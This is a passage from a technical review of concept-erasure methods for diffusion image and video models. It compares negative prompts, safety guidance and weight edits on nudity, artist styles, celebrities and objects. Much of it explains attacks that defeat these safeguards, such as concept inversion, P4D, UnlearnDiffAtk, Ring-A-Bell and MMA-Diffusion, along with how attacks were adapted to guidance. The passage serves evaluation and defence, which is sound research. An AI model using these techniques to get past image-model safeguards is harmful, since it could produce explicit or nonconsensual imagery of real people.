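The negative prompt looks much stronger on the newer models than on version 1.4, especially against MMA-Diffusion's attack prompts. But those prompts succeed only half as often on the newer models even without protection, so the tests are easier. Prompts optimised against the newer models might succeed more often.

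Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with weight edits on FLUX.1-dev. With I2P prompts, NudeNet detected nudity 605 times for the unprotected model, 506 after ESD, 256 after MACE, 199 after EraseAnything (a method developed for this type of model), 173 after UCE and 10 with TraSCE. UCE also sharply reduced image quality, raising FID from 20.41 to 30.71, compared with 21.41 for TraSCE. Weight edits that work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 removed much less nudity on FLUX. The test did not include a plain negative prompt, so it remains open whether this simplest control would also have beaten the weight edits.

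## Which works better for art styles, named people and objects

Users usually get a painter's style, a celebrity's face or a particular object by naming it. This should favour weight edits, which target that name, and make a negative prompt prone to guidance collapse. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the negative prompt that beat ESD on ordinary nudity requests loses to it on objects and people. It is less clear which works better for styles, because two kinds of judge have given opposite answers.

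### Human ratings of erased artists

For their 2023 user study, Gandikota and colleagues erased five modern artists and artistic topics that people had reported Stable Diffusion imitating: Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series "Ajin: Demi-Human". They compared ESD-x with SLD's Medium setting and with a negative prompt, using the artist's name as the text to avoid for the latter two. The prompts were generic, such as "Art by" or "A design of" followed by the name.

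For each rating, participants saw five real works by an artist and one other image, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image. The 13 participants gave about 170 ratings each. To measure damage to other styles, the study also included images in one artist's style from a model from which a different artist's style had been erased.

| Images shown | Erased artist | Other artists |
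|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3.21 ± 0.15 | – |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 ± 0.16 | 2.44 ± 0.15 |
| SLD Medium | 2.00 ± 0.14 | 2.50 ± 0.16 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 2.92 ± 0.18 |

For comparison, participants rated real works by the same artist 3.85 and real works by a similar artist 3.16. The unmodified model's imitations were thus about as convincing as a similar artist's real works.

ESD-x did best at both removing the erased style and preserving others. It brought the erased style close to the lowest possible rating and lowered the ratings of other styles by about 0.3 points, compared with almost 0.8 for the negative prompt. The margins for SLD and the negative prompt overlap in both columns, so the results don't show which of those two is better. With 13 participants and five artists, the 95% margins may understate how much the results would differ with another panel or set of artists.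 The ratings measure only resemblance, so a picture that no longer looked like art would also have scored 1.

Pham and colleagues later ran a larger study with 50 participants, using the prompt "A painting in the style of" plus the artist's name. Across seven erasure methods, including a negative prompt and SLD, pictures of the erased styles averaged 1.31 on a similar five-point scale. This suggests that most methods suppress a style when a short prompt names it, but an average across methods can't show which one does so best.

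### The same styles judged by GPT-4o

Jain and colleagues got a very different result when they used GPT-4o to identify the styles. They suppressed Van Gogh while trying to keep Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, and suppressed Kelly McKernan while trying to keep four other modern styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which GPT-4o recognised the intended style, which should be low for the erased artist and high for the others.

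| Control | Van Gogh erased | Other styles | McKernan erased | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 94.9 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 47.4 | 82.7 | 25.0 | 65.4 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 78.5 | 10.0 | 69.6 |
| TraSCE | 41.2 | 85.3 | 10.0 | 66.2 |
| ESD-x | 100.0 | 89.2 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| UCE | 80.0 | 91.1 | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| RECE | 75.0 | 92.4 | 30.0 | 68.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 85.0 | 96.0 | 55.0 | 69.2 |

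By this measure, ESD-x removed nothing, and the negative prompt removed more of both styles than any weight edit did. However, the negative prompt also lost about 12 points on the other famous painters, compared with four for UCE and six for ESD-x. In the McKernan test, it lost less than two points on the other styles, which is less than UCE lost.

The erased-style percentages are consistent with samples of only 16 to 20 images (47.36% is 9 of 19, and 81.25% is 13 of 16). The 95% Wilson interval is about 27% to 68% for 9 of 19, and about 58% to 92% for UCE's 16 of 20. On Van Gogh, the gap between the negative prompt and ESD-x is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between the negative prompt and UCE is borderline. The order of the negative prompt, SAFREE and TraSCE on Van Gogh depends on one or two images.

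The prompts, unlike the small sample, may help explain the contradiction over ESD-x, which human judges rated as achieving almost complete removal. One prompt shown by Jain and colleagues, "Whimsical fairy tale scene by Kelly McKernan", describes a subject as well as naming the artist. A model that no longer responds to the name can still draw a fairy-tale scene in a related style, and a judge asked to name the artist may choose McKernan from the subject alone. The 2023 study tested style more strictly by having participants compare each image with five real works.

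A small human study in the TraSCE paper also favored other methods over ESD. Its 23 participants compared pictures from TraSCE, ESD and SLD for eight Van Gogh prompts and chose the one that least resembled his style while still following the prompt. TraSCE received 46% of the votes, SLD 36% and ESD 18%. A picture that had lost both the style and the subject would have scored well in the 2023 study, but should lose votes in this one because participants also considered whether it followed the prompt. The TraSCE study did not include a plain negative prompt.

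ESD-x is the better choice for suppressing an artist's style if users type little more than the artist's name. A negative prompt may be better for prompts that also describe the scene, though the evidence for that comes from about 20 pictures per artist.

### Objects and celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.4

For objects and people, detectors can be used to check whether the concept is present, and the samples are much larger. Pham and colleagues generated 500 images per concept from the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the name. They used ResNet-50 for the ten ImageNet classes and GIPHY's celebrity detector for Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector still recognised the concept.

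| Control | Ten objects | Brad Pitt | Angelina Jolie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| SLD Medium | 23.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ESD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the cross-attention layers so that the concept's words receive little attention. Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute images for the erased name, such as clowns for a celebrity, and penalises changes to weights that are important for generating everything else.

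All five weight edits removed more than the negative prompt, most of them by a wide margin. For the two celebrities, the averages were 44.7% for the negative prompt, 5.0% for SLD and 0.4% for ESD. Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods are effective when the prompt names the concept. That is generous to the negative prompt, which left a recognisable Angelina Jolie in almost half the images. They then recovered the concepts from all of these models with learned inputs, so the table shows how the methods handle ordinary prompts, not how well they withstand attacks.

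ESD's near-perfect score on objects depends on the test. In the original ESD paper, which used the slightly different prompt "an image of a [class name]", ESD-u left 12.6% of the erased objects recognisable, and 54.2% of churches. Pham and colleagues found churches in only 0.8% of images.

### Whether guidance collapse explains the weak negative prompt

Guidance collapse would explain this kind of failure, since the prompt "A photo of a church" and the negative prompt "church" should give nearly the same prediction. Neither experiment measured the gap between the two predictions, so this explanation is an inference, though other results allow a partial check.

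The celebrity scores support the idea that the fallback decides the outcome. SLD, which at full strength falls back on the empty prediction, left 5% of faces recognisable, compared with 45% for a negative prompt.

One test in the TraSCE paper points to the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues used the prompt "photo of a guitar" with "guitar" as the negative prompt and measured the distance between the guided prediction and the negative-prompt prediction at each step. The two were closer with standard negative prompting than with the version anchored at the empty-prompt prediction, especially in the later steps.

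The results for individual objects are less clear. If the sampler falls back on unamplified guidance, the classes that the model draws most reliably should survive erasure most often. The table orders the classes by how often the unmodified model drew them recognisably in the tests of Pham and colleagues. It compares the negative-prompt results from those tests with those of Jain and colleagues, who used "Image of a" and the class name.

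| Class | None | SLD Medium | Negative prompt, Pham and colleagues | Negative prompt, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 25.2 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 12.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| Church | 79.6 | 20.6 | 25.4 | 21.2 |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 20.6 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 19.8 | 39.4 | 26.8 |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
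| Golf ball | 96.2 | 60.2 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 52.8 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 17.0 | 62.4 | 0.0 |

In Pham and colleagues' tests, the pattern is close to what collapse predicts. The rank correlation between the "None" and negative-prompt columns is about 0.92, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. The correlation between the "None" and SLD columns is 0.69, so part of the pattern may arise under any control that removes only some of the images.

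The pattern disappears in the other experiment, where the correlation measured against the unmodified model's scores is about −0.16 and the negative prompt removed the French horn completely. A different negative prompt could explain this. Jain and colleagues describe theirs only as a negative concept specific to each class, so it may have included extra words, which would move the two predictions apart.

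SLD's results on golf balls and parachutes do not fit either, since it left more of them than the negative prompt did. One possible explanation, also an inference, is that the round outline of a ball or canopy may already exist when SLD Medium's warm-up ends, whereas a person's identity depends on finer details that form later.

Guidance collapse probably contributes to the negative prompt's weak effect, but these results don't show how much. A direct test would be to generate images from the same prompts at a guidance scale of 1 without a negative prompt. If collapse is the main cause, the detector should recognise the objects about as often in those images as in the ones made with the negative prompt.

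### The cost to other objects

The figures so far cover only the erased concept. In their object test, Jain and colleagues also measured how often ResNet-50 recognised the other nine classes while each control suppressed the tenth.

| Control | Erased class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Negative prompt | 19.4% | 56.9% |
| TraSCE | 0.06% | 55.8% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
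| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |
| RECE | 0.3% | 78.5% |

The negative prompt did worse than all three weight edits in both columns. TraSCE nearly eliminated the erased class, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. The plain negative prompt accounts for almost all of that loss, and TraSCE's two repairs added about one point. Such a loss is expected because negative prompting pushes every request away from the negative prompt's text.

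Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to the lists of preserved concepts that UCE and RECE receive and an inference-time control lacks. This may explain part of the gap. If the lists included the nine classes used in the test, the scores for UCE and RECE would overstate how well they protect unlisted objects. But ESD-u receives no such list and still kept more of the other objects than the negative prompt did.

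Jain and colleagues also show examples in which TraSCE preserves close neighbours of the erased concept better than SLD and SAFREE. TraSCE generated an undistorted sloth with "koala" suppressed and a normal moon with "Sun" suppressed. A few chosen pictures are much weaker evidence than a 22-point fall across ten classes. The classifier has biases, and for example tends to label aerial scenes as parachutes, but that bias affects every row of the table.

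The evidence favours a closed-form edit such as UCE or RECE over a negative prompt for stopping Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing one object. RECE removed more than the negative prompt did, with almost no measured damage to the other classes.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1

In newer image models, which method works better depends on the model. In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium and FLUX.1-dev on five artists and five celebrities, including Elon Musk and Taylor Swift. GPT-4o wrote 100 prompts for each concept. They tested the weight edits only on FLUX.1, because those methods support it.

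The paper's own method does not change the model's weights. It runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman", and averages the differences between their text activations in a middle layer. The sampler then adds this average, called a steering vector, to the text activations in layers 3 to 10 at every step.

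The celebrity columns show the GIPHY detector's score. The style columns show how similar the image's texture statistics are to those of the unmodified model's image, with a score of 1 for an unchanged image. Lower is better in all four columns.

| Control | People, SD 3.5 | People, FLUX.1 | Styles, SD 3.5 | Styles, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 0.613 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative prompt | 0.034 | 0.532 | 0.180 | 0.217 |
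| SLD | 0.029 | 0.433 | 0.271 | 0.234 |
| TraSCE | 0.061 | – | 0.167 | – |
| Concept Ablation | – | 0.192 | – | 0.362 |
| UCE | – | 0.117 | – | 0.209 |
| ESD | – | 0.059 | – | 0.220 |
| Steering vector | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.137 | 0.192 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a plain negative prompt nearly eliminated celebrity likenesses, and TraSCE did no better. On FLUX.1, the negative prompt barely worked, while ESD and UCE removed most of the likenesses.

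Li and colleagues argue that prompt-based controls fail on models of this type because the concepts are deeply embedded, the range of meanings is wide, and the T5 text encoder makes each word's vector depend on its context. But the negative prompt worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has the same general design and also uses T5, so these reasons do not explain the difference. The guidance-distilled design of FLUX.1-dev is a more likely cause.

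The same experiment bears on whether a plain negative prompt would beat weight edits against nudity, which the TraSCE tests on FLUX left open. At least in this implementation, the negative prompt did not reduce the NudeNet score, which was 0.364 with it and 0.359 without protection. The weight edits lowered the score to 0.239 for ESD, 0.167 for UCE and 0.044 for Concept Ablation.

The style results are harder to interpret. On FLUX.1, the negative prompt scored about as well as UCE and ESD, but the score only measures how much an image's textures changed, so a different painting by the same artist could also score well. The experiment didn't test whether the artist could still be identified, so it can't show that the negative prompt removed any style on FLUX.1.

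### Video models

Negative prompts also did poorly on two text-to-video models, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B, in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026). The paper tested two other methods, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning, the second of which changes the model's weights. Its own method, CLEAR, works inside the text encoder without changing the weights. CLEAR searches for the layer where prompts with and without the concept differ most clearly, splits that layer's activations into many separate features, and subtracts the ones specific to the concept.

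The object columns give the percentage of video frames that still contained the object, averaged over the same ten ImageNet classes. The people columns give the similarity between the generated face and the real person's, averaged over five public figures. Lower is better in every column.

| Control | Objects, Wan | Objects, CogVideoX | People, Wan | People, CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 56.2% | 0.496 | 0.436 |
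| Negative prompt | 54.3% | 26.9% | 0.252 | 0.341 |
| SAFREE | 28.1% | 14.6% | 0.110 | 0.307 |
| T2VUnlearning | 24.5% | 7.4% | 0.022 | 0.208 |
| CLEAR | 12.8% | 8.2% | 0.015 | 0.180 |

Two published averages for CogVideoX do not match the individual results they are based on, so the table gives recomputed values. CLEAR's object rate changes from the published 7.1% to 8.2%, which puts T2VUnlearning slightly ahead of CLEAR on that model. The unprotected model's face similarity changes from 0.464 to 0.436.

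On Wan, the negative prompt reduced the number of frames showing the objects by about an eighth, but three classes became more common, including English springers, which rose from 23.6% of frames to 30.6%. Xie and colleagues used one fixed random seed for these videos, so small changes in a single class may be noise. The gap between the negative prompt and T2VUnlearning, however, appears on both models and for both kinds of concept.

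On the smaller model, CogVideoX, the weight edit T2VUnlearning lowered a standard visual quality score from 0.551 to 0.391, while the negative prompt lowered it only to 0.511. On Wan, both methods scored about 0.665. An operator of CogVideoX would therefore have to accept visibly worse video to get much stronger removal.

Xie and colleagues also tested five painters on Wan, scoring how well each video matched the artist's style. The average score rose from 0.183 without protection to 0.202 with a negative prompt, so the erased style became slightly stronger. T2VUnlearning reduced the score to 0.125, but it also lowered the preservation score, which appears to track the other four artists' styles, from 0.183 to 0.141. CLEAR reduced the erased style's score to 0.096 and kept the preservation score at 0.169.

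## Recovering a concept through the text input

After testing the protected models with named prompts, Pham and colleagues attacked them with concept inversion. Shin and colleagues later used the same technique to repair safety guidance on an edited model.

### What concept inversion tests

Concept inversion adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary and fits the word's vector to a few example pictures of the concept. It uses the same objective that trained the model but keeps the weights fixed. The method is based on textual inversion, which lets users add their own subjects to an image model.

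The test assumes that one vector can hold little information about how something looks. So if the invented word makes an erased model draw a convincing church, most of the knowledge of churches must still be in the model.

The attacker in this test has the model's weights and code, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example pictures through an image search, and has moderate computing power, but may not change the weights. Pham and colleagues add this restriction because fine-tuning on enough examples would easily bring the concept back. Few real attackers have the weights but cannot train them, so concept inversion is more useful as a diagnostic of whether the text input can still produce the concept.

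The diagnostic works only if inversion cannot teach the model a new concept, and it might, because the vector comes from pictures of the concept. Pham and colleagues tested this with two control experiments. In the first, they applied textual inversion to unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. A search of LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, had found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099. In the second, they trained two models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and tried to recover the zero from both. In both experiments, inversion worked much worse for concepts that the model had seen rarely or never.

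These controls support the method, but they are small, and their results are example pictures without scores. They don't show how good a recovered picture must be to prove that the model kept the concept. The later experiments contain another rough check. The unmodified model draws a recognisable cassette player in only 6.4% of images, and after inversion the seven protected models scored between 2.4% and 9.4% on this class. Inversion did not give them an ability that the original lacked, though the classifier may be bad at recognising cassette players.

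### Results across seven methods

Pham and colleagues applied inversion to a negative prompt, SLD and five weight edits, using the same detectors as in their tests with prompts that named the concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector recognised the supposedly erased concept after inversion. The first row is the unmodified model's score when the prompt names the concept.

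| Control | Ten objects | Two celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, by name | 77.9 | 90.9 |
| Negative prompt | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| SLD Medium | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| ESD | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 45.5 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 40.3 | 67.1 |

Averaged over the seven methods, recognition of objects rose from 9.9% before the attack to 57.9% after it. For celebrities it rose from 8.2% to 65.6%. (The paper's text gives 67.1%, but the seven averages in its own results work out at 65.6%.)

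Recovery rates varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. After Forget-Me-Not, inversion recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but churches and English springers in none. After ESD, recovery ranged from 6.2% for cassette players to 94.2% for parachutes, with golf balls at 28.6%. Some concepts therefore resisted the attack, but this does not prove that the edit removed them cleanly, because a badly damaged model also resists inversion when it can't draw much of anything. Pham and colleagues looked at a handful of failed recoveries and found that those models could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

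For artists' styles, human raters scored the erased models' pictures 1.31 out of 5 for resemblance before inversion and about 3.7 afterwards, which was higher than the score for the unmodified model's imitations. The invented word is learned from the artist's real works, so it can describe the style more closely than the artist's name does. Part of the recovered likeness may therefore come from those works and not from what the erased model kept.

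Inversion also raised the erased models' average NudeNet count of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 26 to 171, above the unmodified model's 100. But Pham and colleagues added the invented word to every prompt, including the many that do not ask for nudity, so the attacked models received more explicit requests than the unmodified one. The erased models can still draw nudity, but the count of 171 doesn't measure how much of that ability survived.

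### Negative prompts and SLD under inversion

Standard textual inversion recovered concepts from the five weight-edited models but failed against the negative prompt and SLD. The sampling formulas suggest that this is because guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged. Textual inversion should then find an invented word that acts like another name for the concept, and guidance opposes that word just as it opposes the name. In the earlier two-number example, where the concept's prediction is $(1,0)$, a negative prompt gives $(1,0)$ for both the name and the invented word, while ordinary CFG gives $(7.5,0)$.

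Pham and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that the guided result had to match what ordinary CFG would produce for the concept. In the example, the invented word would need a prediction of about $(1.87,0)$, because $1 + 7.5\,(1.87-1) \approx 7.5$. It would have to evoke the concept almost twice as strongly as the concept's own name does. SLD was harder to attack because its momentum term makes each step depend on earlier ones, and tracking all of them takes a lot of memory. The attack approximates the earlier steps, and Pham and colleagues found that more memory gave a better approximation.

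After this adaptation, the guided models drew the ten objects about as often as the unmodified model did. Guidance may be harder to attack, since the attacker needs a custom method and must know what text the operator is steering away from. But it may also leave more of the model's knowledge intact, since inversion restored 76% to 80% of objects from the guided models and only 40% to 60% from the edited ones.

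Guidance never changes the weights, so the claim about intact knowledge is true without any experiment. The guided models are more useful for comparison, because they show what inversion scores when nothing is missing. On objects, the weight edits scored roughly half to three quarters as much, which suggests that they removed or damaged something. On celebrities, inversion recovered only 72% to 73% from the guided models, although the unmodified model scores 91% when prompted by name. Concept Ablation's 76.6% is therefore as high as expected from a model that had lost nothing, and Selective Amnesia's 67.1% is not far below.

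The comparison is also uneven, because Pham and colleagues adapted the attack to guidance but used the standard search on the weight edits. A search designed for a particular edit might recover more of the concept, so the lower scores are only a minimum for how much of it the edited models retain.

The extra difficulty of attacking guidance matters little in practice, because running the search on a model requires its weights, and anyone who has them can remove the guidance. On released models, a weight edit is therefore the better obstacle, since undoing it takes example pictures and computing time, but the results in the table show that it is still weak.

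Inversion countered SLD's Weak and Medium settings and, in most cases, Strong. The strongest setting, Max, was the hardest to defeat, but it could also change the content of a picture completely. Pham and colleagues support this with example images of artists' styles, not success rates, so the size of Max's advantage is unknown.

### How the four sets of attack prompts differ

On a hosted service, attacks that produce ordinary text are the greater threat. The four sets of adversarial prompts used in the nudity tests came from such attacks. Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether the search needs access to the diffusion model itself. Kim, Min and Yang (2024) make the same distinction in *R.A.C.E*, where they call the two kinds white-box and black-box.

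| Attack | Uses the diffusion model? | What the search tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| P4D | Yes | The original model's noise predictions for the concept |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Yes | The noise in a picture that shows the concept |
| Ring-A-Bell | No | A representation of the concept in the text encoder's space |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | The meaning of a forbidden request in the space of a stand-in model such as CLIP |

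P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search for text that makes a particular protected model behave like the unprotected one. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion search for unusual text that the encoder places near the forbidden concept, because any model with a similar encoder should respond to it. MMA-Diffusion can also alter an input picture imperceptibly to get past safety mechanisms in image editing.

These labels describe how an attack finds its prompts, but an experimenter can use the prompts differently. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats P4D's prompts as a black-box test because it applies an existing list of them to every defence. It also runs white-box versions of Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which use the protected model.

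Attacks succeed much more often when their prompts are optimised against each defence than when they reuse a fixed list. On the fixed UnlearnDiffAtk list, ESD failed on 15% of prompts in one laboratory and 30% in another, and AdvUnlearn failed on none. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, optimised the prompts against each model and report success rates of 80% against ESD and 21% against AdvUnlearn. They count any body part that NudeNet detects as nudity, and this broad rule may explain part of the gap.

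The negative prompt's scores on P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also come from fixed lists, so they probably understate what an attacker could do by targeting the negative prompt directly. The negative prompt beats ESD on the UnlearnDiffAtk list, but it might not do so against a new attack.

### Erasers trained against attacks

Kim and colleagues' R.A.C.E. was one of the first methods to add adversarial training to concept erasure. Most attacks that use the diffusion model search across many noise levels, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Kim and colleagues found that searching at one noise level was enough to make an ESD model generate nudity again. They added this faster search to ESD's training and reduced the success rate of the leading white-box attack on nudity by 30 percentage points.

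Yin and colleagues compared such methods with their own, S-GRACE, on the same 142 nudity prompts. Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE trains the text encoder. STEREO, another recent method, changes the noise-predicting network and trains against inputs found by concept inversion. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Yin and colleagues ran some of these tests themselves and took the other results from earlier papers with matching settings.

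| Eraser | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (no adversarial training) | 26.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | – |
| R.A.C.E. | 19.7 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.9 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 57.8 |
| STEREO | 7.8 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 5.6 |
| S-GRACE | 5.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 59.9 |

Adversarial training helped against text attacks. S-GRACE failed on 18 of 142 prompts under UnlearnDiffAtk, while ESD failed on about four in five. Concept inversion still defeated three of the four adversarially trained erasers on more than half the prompts. AdvUnlearn failed on 82 prompts under inversion, compared with 30 under UnlearnDiffAtk.

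STEREO was the exception, with only eight failures under inversion. It was trained against this kind of search, so its score is good evidence that the training worked but weaker evidence that it resists attacks in general. More P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk prompts succeeded against it than against AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE.

Yin and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training but weaken the attacks used in it, leaving the model open to stronger ones. An accurate search averages over many combinations of noise and noise level, while R.A.C.E. uses a single combination throughout a search and AdvUnlearn draws one new combination at each step. On three partly erased models, they used CLIP scores to measure how closely images from the learned inputs matched the target concept. The average score was 26.2 for a thorough search, 25.0 for AdvUnlearn's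 approach and 23.8 for the single combination.

S-GRACE adds a term that keeps the learned input close in meaning to the target concept, which raised the single-combination score to 24.7. Without this term, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 74% of prompts instead of 13%. In the same comparison, S-GRACE took about four minutes to erase a concept, while STEREO took 40 and AdvUnlearn took 1,170. Yin and colleagues list its weakness against concept inversion as a limitation.

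The results also depend on which part of the model the developer trains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, applied every eraser to the noise-predicting network. There, AdvUnlearn failed on 64.8% of prompts under UnlearnDiffAtk, three times the rate of the text-encoder version. They report 14.1% for STEREO and 64.8% for Receler, where Yin and colleagues found more than twice that rate for STEREO and 42.3% for Receler. AEGIS itself failed on 8.5% of prompts under UnlearnDiffAtk and 12.1% under P4D, with better image quality than SalUn, the next most robust method in that comparison. These figures come from AEGIS's own developers, whose main comparison covered P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell but not concept inversion. Neither their comparison nor the one by Yin and colleagues includes a negative prompt or safety guidance.

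TEA, the newest text-encoder method, takes about five seconds to train. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it failed on an average of 1.1% of the MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts, about the same as AdvUnlearn's 1.4%. Farashah and colleagues also found it the most robust method against their three white-box attacks on that version. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA's average was 7.5%, compared with 25.1% for SAFREE and 42.8% without protection.

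Robustness varies with the concept. In tests by Yin and colleagues, S-GRACE, Receler and STEREO blocked all 50 Van Gogh prompts under each of the three text attacks, though zero failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, S-GRACE failed on 38% of violence prompts and 73% of prompts about illegal activity, and R.A.C.E. did worse on both (68% and 80%). Yin and colleagues attribute these failures to the complexity of the concepts, which the inputs found during S-GRACE's training kept missing.

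S-GRACE's edited encoder also protects less well when moved to a related model. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 12.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 22.7% on version 1.5 and 44.0% on DreamShaper, a community-made variant. With their original encoders, version 1.5 and DreamShaper had attack success rates above 90%.

### Whether erasure works like an input filter

Pham and colleagues conclude that existing erasure methods are probably performing "input filtering". By this they mean that the edited model itself, rather than a separate prompt filter, has learned to respond differently to the concept's name and similar text, but can still draw the concept when given other inputs.

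The invented words also work in the original model. For example, a word learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased made unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce images in that style. The original model probably had many inputs that led to Van Gogh's style, and the edit blocked only some of them. This explanation is simpler than Pham and colleagues' view that erasure moves the concept to new vectors, and it fits the result at least as well. If the edit had moved the concept, the original model would have no reason to respond to the new location.

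Li and colleagues provide more direct support by comparing the noise predictions of the original model and an ESD model for five related words. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions had shifted substantially for "nudity" and its close synonym "naked", but had changed little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure".

*Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024) also reproduces erased concepts, such as a zebra, from edited models by using diffusion models' ability to combine several concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reviews later attacks and still describes many erasure methods as retaining traces of the removed concept.

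The claim that weight edits act as input filters fits some edits better than others. A pure input filter would leave the rest of the model intact, but inversion recovered far fewer objects from Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not than from the guided models. STEREO rarely fails under inversion, which shows that an edit can block most of the inputs this search finds. The evidence for the claim is strongest for simpler methods, such as ESD and UCE, and for concepts with many associated words.

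Methods that train only the text encoder, such as AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and TEA, leave the noise-predicting network unchanged, so it can still draw everything it could before. Yet these methods are among the most robust against text attacks. On a hosted service, where every request must pass through the edited encoder, filtering the input well may be enough.

Farashah and colleagues derive a condition for when it is enough. TEA trains the encoder so that a second network cannot distinguish prompts containing the concept from matched safe prompts. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the edited model shows the concept for prompts that ask for it, and $R_s$ the same probability for safe prompts. Then

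$$R_c \le R_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d, \qquad d = 2\,\max_{\eta}\,\bigl|\,\Pr_{\text{concept}}[\eta = 1] - \Pr_{\text{safe}}[\eta = 1]\,\bigr| ,$$

where $\eta$ ranges over a family of yes-or-no classifiers that read the encoder's output. Suppose the best classifier says "yes" to 30% of the concept prompts and 10% of the safe ones. Then $d = 0.4$, and the concept can appear at most 20 percentage points more often for concept prompts than for safe ones. If no classifier can separate the two groups, the two rates are equal.

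The bound applies only to the kinds of prompts that define $R_c$ and $R_s$, so it does not cover an input that an attacker has optimised to lie outside both groups. A learned vector may be such an input. Farashah and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could separate the two groups after training. TEA made them harder to separate at every layer of the encoder, but separation was still possible, so the second term of the bound does not vanish.

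## Recovering a concept through noise, input images or fine-tuning

The attacks described so far look for a text input that an edit failed to cover. An experimenter can also keep the prompt and change something else, such as the sampler's noise, the image that sampling starts from, or the weights. These tests show how much of a concept remains after an edit and how much protection the edit gives once users have the weights.

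### Steering away from a concept or removing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two possible effects of a weight edit. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer guides the model toward the concept, but the model can still generate it if guided there another way. In destruction-based removal, the name still guides the model as before, but images of the concept have become so unlikely that the model generates something similar instead.

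To tell the two apart, they used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One test adds extra noise at every sampling step, so that sampling explores more widely and may reach the concept by chance. Another runs the unmodified model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model for the rest. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the same rate for concepts that were not erased, where higher is better.

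| Method | Named prompt | Extra noise | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
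| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

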